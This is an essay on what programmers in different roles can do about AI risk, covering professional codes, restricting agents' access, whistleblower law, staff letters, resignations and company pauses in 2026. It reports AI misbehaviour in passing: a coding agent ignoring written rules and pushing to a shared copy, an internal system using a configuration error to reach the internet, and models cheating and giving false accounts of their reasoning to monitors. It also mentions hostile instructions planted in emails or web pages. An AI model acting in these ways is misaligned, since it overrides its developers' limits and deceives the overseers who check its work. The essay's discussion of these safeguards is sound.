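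Most programmers can ignore both codes without legal consequence. They need no licence to write software, and many never join a professional society. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Betz and Penzenstadler, 2025) cites research suggesting that the ACM code has no influence on ethical decisions about software. It also cites a small interview study in which software engineers seemed to see themselves mainly as carrying out other people's decisions. A code can still help someone who has already decided to object, because she can point to a published standard instead of her own scruples.

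### Harms that many people cause together

The codes clearly cover uncertain harms, since both mention dangers that are only possible. They apply less clearly to distant harms, because an engineer has to report a danger she "reasonably" believes in, and reasonable people's estimates of when general intelligence will arrive differ by decades. But if she gives a serious accident a 5% chance and can explain why, she has found a potential danger in the ordinary sense.

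The codes are least suited to harms that thousands of people produce together. Suppose 1,000 engineers each approve one change to a model, and each change adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a disaster. Every engineer could reasonably call her own change safe, yet together the changes add about one in a thousand. A rule that each person should check her own work will not catch this, so somebody has to be responsible for the total risk.

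The ACM code partly deals with the problem. According to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, computing professionals have a collective obligation under the code as well as an individual one, and leaders should take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Under the IEEE code, engineers should cooperate in efforts to deal with grave public concerns caused by software. Neither code specifies how much an individual owes to such an effort, so it would be hard to argue from them that a games programmer has to leave her job because of a training run at another company.

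### Developers who build products on models

Many more programmers build products on other companies' models than train models themselves. Those who build products decide what a deployed model can access, so premise 4 is easiest to defend in their case.

Written instructions to the model are a weak safeguard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes coding agents given a file of rules about what they may not do. One agent ignored a rule written in capitals and twice sent its changes to the project's shared copy. The blog concludes that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point and can block an action regardless of the model's output.

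Suppose an agent handles 2,000 customer requests a day and tries to do something destructive in one of every 10,000, or about once every five days. If the agent has a password that lets it delete customer records, the company will soon lose some. If the password only lets it read them, an attempt to delete them produces an error message and a log entry. The company can also let the agent prepare refunds and have a person approve the large ones. If large refunds make up 1% of requests and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 40 minutes a day.

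The developer should also test the agent with hostile input, because an email or web page can contain instructions that the agent treats as its user's. She needs records of what the agent did, and a way to stop it that doesn't rely on the agent following instructions. When something goes wrong, she can tell the model's supplier and anyone the agent affected. All this takes days or weeks of work and makes the product slower, but relaxing an unnecessary restriction later is much easier than recovering leaked data.

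These measures mainly reduce accidents and misuse that can happen now. They would do less against a system that could get around a password check on its own. People would still be less likely to lose control of such a system if it started with little access and they had practiced switching it off.

Developers can also influence AI companies as customers. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates will name whatever practice they think their new employer wants to hear. Amodei's account also makes his own strategy look good. Still, a developer choosing between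 two similar models loses little by asking both suppliers for their safety tests and explaining the decision to the one they reject.

### Programmers who do neither

A programmer who maintains a hospital's booking system may never add an AI model to it, but other people's AI agents can still attack it. Her most useful contribution may be ordinary security work, such as installing updates, removing old accounts and checking code from outside contributors. In December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, called for a rapid move to "post-quantum" cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi linked the call to recent advances in breaking codes and told readers that upgrading "plausibly means you". These security measures protect her users even if no AI system ever attacks the booking system.

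She could also change to safety research. Andrew Critch's advice to quit and study, as Raemon reports it in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously"*, is less drastic than it sounds. Critch had in mind roughly six months to two years of study, and the three years of savings were meant to prevent money worries. He also advised people to spend half an hour deciding whether four hours of thought would be useful. Raemon suggests writing down a plan and showing it to two to four people who think differently from one another. If they all think it makes sense, it is probably worth trying.

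Raemon also warns that the work can wear people down. After years of telling everyone that the world was burning, he had become increasingly miserable, and he had seen the same happen to others. He compares the work to a marathon. His advice is from 2018 and assumed a wait of ten or twenty years, so someone who now expects general intelligence in two might want to go faster. But a person who burns out after six months is still unlikely to finish anything useful in that time.

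Anyone can do political work, and programmers can help legislators with practical questions such as what an auditor can learn from a company's logs. The proposals they could support differ widely. Amodei wants the US to require risk assessments, independent tests and a waiting period before companies use powerful new models to develop better ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Writing to a representative takes an evening, and a programmer who does so can change her mind afterwards, but a bad law is much harder to reverse.

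### Engineers who train frontier models

The engineers who train the most capable models see many of the dangers first, and they usually give up more by acting on them. The least drastic step is to report a problem inside the company. Before the July break-in, some OpenAI staff had seen signs that others failed to understand, so a report has to reach someone who can stop a training run. An engineer can also refuse to approve a model that she doesn't believe is safe.

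Programmers who work on capabilities can also transfer to a safety team at the same company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 others. Someone who transfers keeps her salary and can probably go back. She also stops advancing capabilities, and the company keeps an employee who worries about the danger.

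The table compares steps open to programmers in the three positions.

| Position | Step | Main cost | How easily she can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds products on models | Restrict an agent's access | Days of work, a slower product | Easily |
| Builds products on models | Change supplier | Weeks of new testing | At about the same cost again |
| Does neither | Improve the security of her software | Ordinary working time | Rarely any need to |
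| Does neither | Study safety full-time | Six months to two years of income | She can return to programming, but the income is gone |
| Trains frontier models | Report a danger internally | Possible conflict with managers | She can correct a mistake |
| Trains frontier models | Move to a safety team | Perhaps seniority | Fairly easily |
| Trains frontier models | Refuse an assignment | Possibly the job | With difficulty |
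| Trains frontier models | Resign in public | Salary, unvested shares, access to information | Hardly at all |

### What the law protects

Whistleblower law protects only some people who report a danger. In California, where several leading AI companies are based, a law called SB 53 has since January 2026 forbidden developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, posed by the company's activities through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

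The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or an engineer who improves training speed and notices something alarming. A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over her or authority to investigate the problem. The law does not give the same protection for talking to a journalist.

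Older laws fill some of the gaps. A general California law protects workers who report a suspected breach of the law, but a dangerous decision can be legal. US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That protection became relevant to Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, because knowingly misleading investors about safety could be such a fraud. The European Union's AI Act extended the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and, under certain conditions, people who go public.

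The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in September would let states make their own whistleblower laws, according to the company's head of federal affairs, whom Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. For now, an engineer's protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells, so she should talk to a lawyer before taking any document out of the company.

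### Two protests at Google

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone video. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protesters had made a specific demand that their employer could meet by itself.

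The effect on the Pentagon was much smaller, because it continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles.

Alex Turner tried something similar at Google DeepMind in 2026, when Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He organized a petition backed by more than 250 employees and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, NDTV reports. He resigned in July. Google says it still opposes mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objects that nothing binds it to these commitments. He tried less drastic steps before resigning, as the IEEE code recommends, and his proposal gave the company specific terms to accept or reject.

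Many more people signed in 2018 than in the later case, and companies then had less to lose by turning down military work, so the two cases don't show that protest has stopped working. But the 2018 success lasted less than seven years, which is a reason to ask for rules that a company can't quietly withdraw.

### The letter and the pauses

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to deliberately slow automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some headlines said otherwise, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

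Signing the letter required little of the signatories, so the letter put little pressure on the companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That is a real benefit if people have been keeping quiet because their colleagues looked calm.

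The dates and the companies' own explanations suggest that incidents involving their models, rather than the letter, led companies to pause some of their work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, writes that the companies took steps to pause training "partly in response" to the letter, but says in the same sentence that they were investigating what their models had done without permission. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, five days before the letter was published. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist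 had signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

By late November the letter had 1,386 signatures. It may have made the pauses easier to defend inside the companies, but nobody has shown that it caused any of them.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's two essays

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to build powerful AI first because they trusted no one else to do it. PBS reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

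Two senior colleagues backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that employees with more seniority were more concerned. Fortune (2026) reports that on that Wednesday Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had called for safeguards before the resignation, which gave him an occasion to press for them again.

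Four days after Coxon left, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Coxon may have influenced when the essay appeared, but four days is a short time to change a company's policy. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

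In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, so the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the earlier pauses. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

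Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But it released new versions of its products on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

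Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks much more is necessary. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants US companies to pause and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. This disagreement matters to an engineer at Anthropic because careful work on the next model reduces the danger if Amodei is right, but may also bring it closer if Lifland is right.

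### Employees who talked to Axios

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The sources described models that cheated more skilfully as they became more capable, and some that gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several also feared that their executives would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

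Two dozen sources show that the worry exists, but not how common it is at companies with thousands of staff. Because the sources were anonymous, readers also can't tell which of them worked directly with the models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it was willing to hold models back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. It had announced on 18 November, before the report appeared, that it was holding back models that needed more time, so Axios' sources can't be credited with that decision either.

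Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. An official hearing would let legislators ask follow-up questions and compare answers with records, but it would expose the employees to more risk than an anonymous conversation.

### Whether someone else will do the work

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Many engineers justify staying in a similar way, saying the company would hire somebody else if they left.

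How much the company loses depends on how hard she is to replace. Suppose an engineer would have stayed for T months, her job is empty for v months after she leaves, and her replacement is less productive by a fraction d. The company loses

v + d × (T − v)

months of her work. If she would have stayed four years, the job is empty for three months and the replacement is 10% less productive, the loss is 3 + 0.1 × 45 = 7.5 months, or about 16% of what she would have done. So the objection is mostly right about an ordinary engineer, though it overstates the case by treating the loss as zero.

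The same calculation applies to a programmer who joins a safety team for four years. If the team would otherwise have hired someone 10% less productive three months later, she adds only 7.5 months of work. If nobody else suitable would have applied, she adds all 48 months. A programmer who wants to lower the risk should therefore look for work that would otherwise go undone. Restricting agents at her own company is often such work, because no outsider can do it.

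A public resignation matters mainly for its effect on other people. Coxon's departure hardly slowed Anthropic's research, but it led two of his colleagues to publicly confirm what he had said. Later resignations will probably get less attention unless the people leaving have something new to report.

Engineers may also become easier to replace. As models do more of the research at AI companies, each person's refusal to do it matters less. If that continues, employees have more power to bargain for safety now than they will in a few years, which is a reason not to delay objecting.

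Companies use the replacement argument too. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Turner accepts part of this. He asked NDTV how soon a company that saw no need to slow down would appear if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped. But he still thinks both should slow down on their own, and he wants the US and then China to agree on limits. The argument supports agreed limits better than it supports racing. If every company builds because it expects the others to, they could all be sincere and still prefer a rule that stopped everybody.

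### Lending a company one's good name

Another objection is that a careful engineer who stays makes her employer look more careful than it is. Amodei's remark that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices gives this some support. A respected safety team may also reassure customers and regulators, even when managers ignore its advice.

Programmers who stay at an AI company can still speak publicly about its risks, as Hubinger and Marks did when they confirmed that their employer has no reliable way to make a superintelligence safe. An outsider could not have said this with the same authority. Insiders can also notice a problem before the company releases a model, but they lose that access when they leave.

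This defence is weaker if the engineer never says anything or never changes a decision. She can test it by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model over the safety team's objections, and showing the note to a friend who does not work there. Otherwise she may accept each small compromise because it is only slightly worse than the last. Independent evaluators working inside companies would reduce the public's reliance on employees' judgment, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Zvi reports that the companies have so far not given them the full access employees have.

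### Whether worrying about AI speeds it up

Some of the people most worried about AI have built the leading AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have always presented their company as the more safety-minded one. Amodei writes that by 2016 the risks had made him question whether to work in the field at all. In November 2026 his company raised $81.3 billion from investors. Sceptics say that warnings about all-powerful machines help to sell them, though Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

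Anthropic wants to show that responsible practices are compatible with success, so that other companies copy them. Zvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development to do this, which pushes its rivals to move faster too. The tradeoff may be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety practices are good enough, but Zvi thinks they are still far from adequate.

Defenders can reply that other companies would have built similar models a little later and with less care. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI or left the field. The evidence is too weak to show whether concern about AI has done more harm than good.

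The objection applies directly to an engineer who joins a frontier company out of concern and spends her days making training faster. It also applies to a researcher who makes models follow instructions more reliably, because that makes them easier to sell, as happened with the early work on learning from human preferences. It hardly applies to a developer who removes an agent's unnecessary passwords, or a programmer who checks the code her company takes from strangers, because their work does almost nothing to speed up AI. Premise 4 is therefore most secure for modest work that leaves models no more capable. Someone who wants to help by joining a frontier company has to show that the safety she adds will outweigh the progress she contributes, and she should ask for evidence of that before accepting the job.
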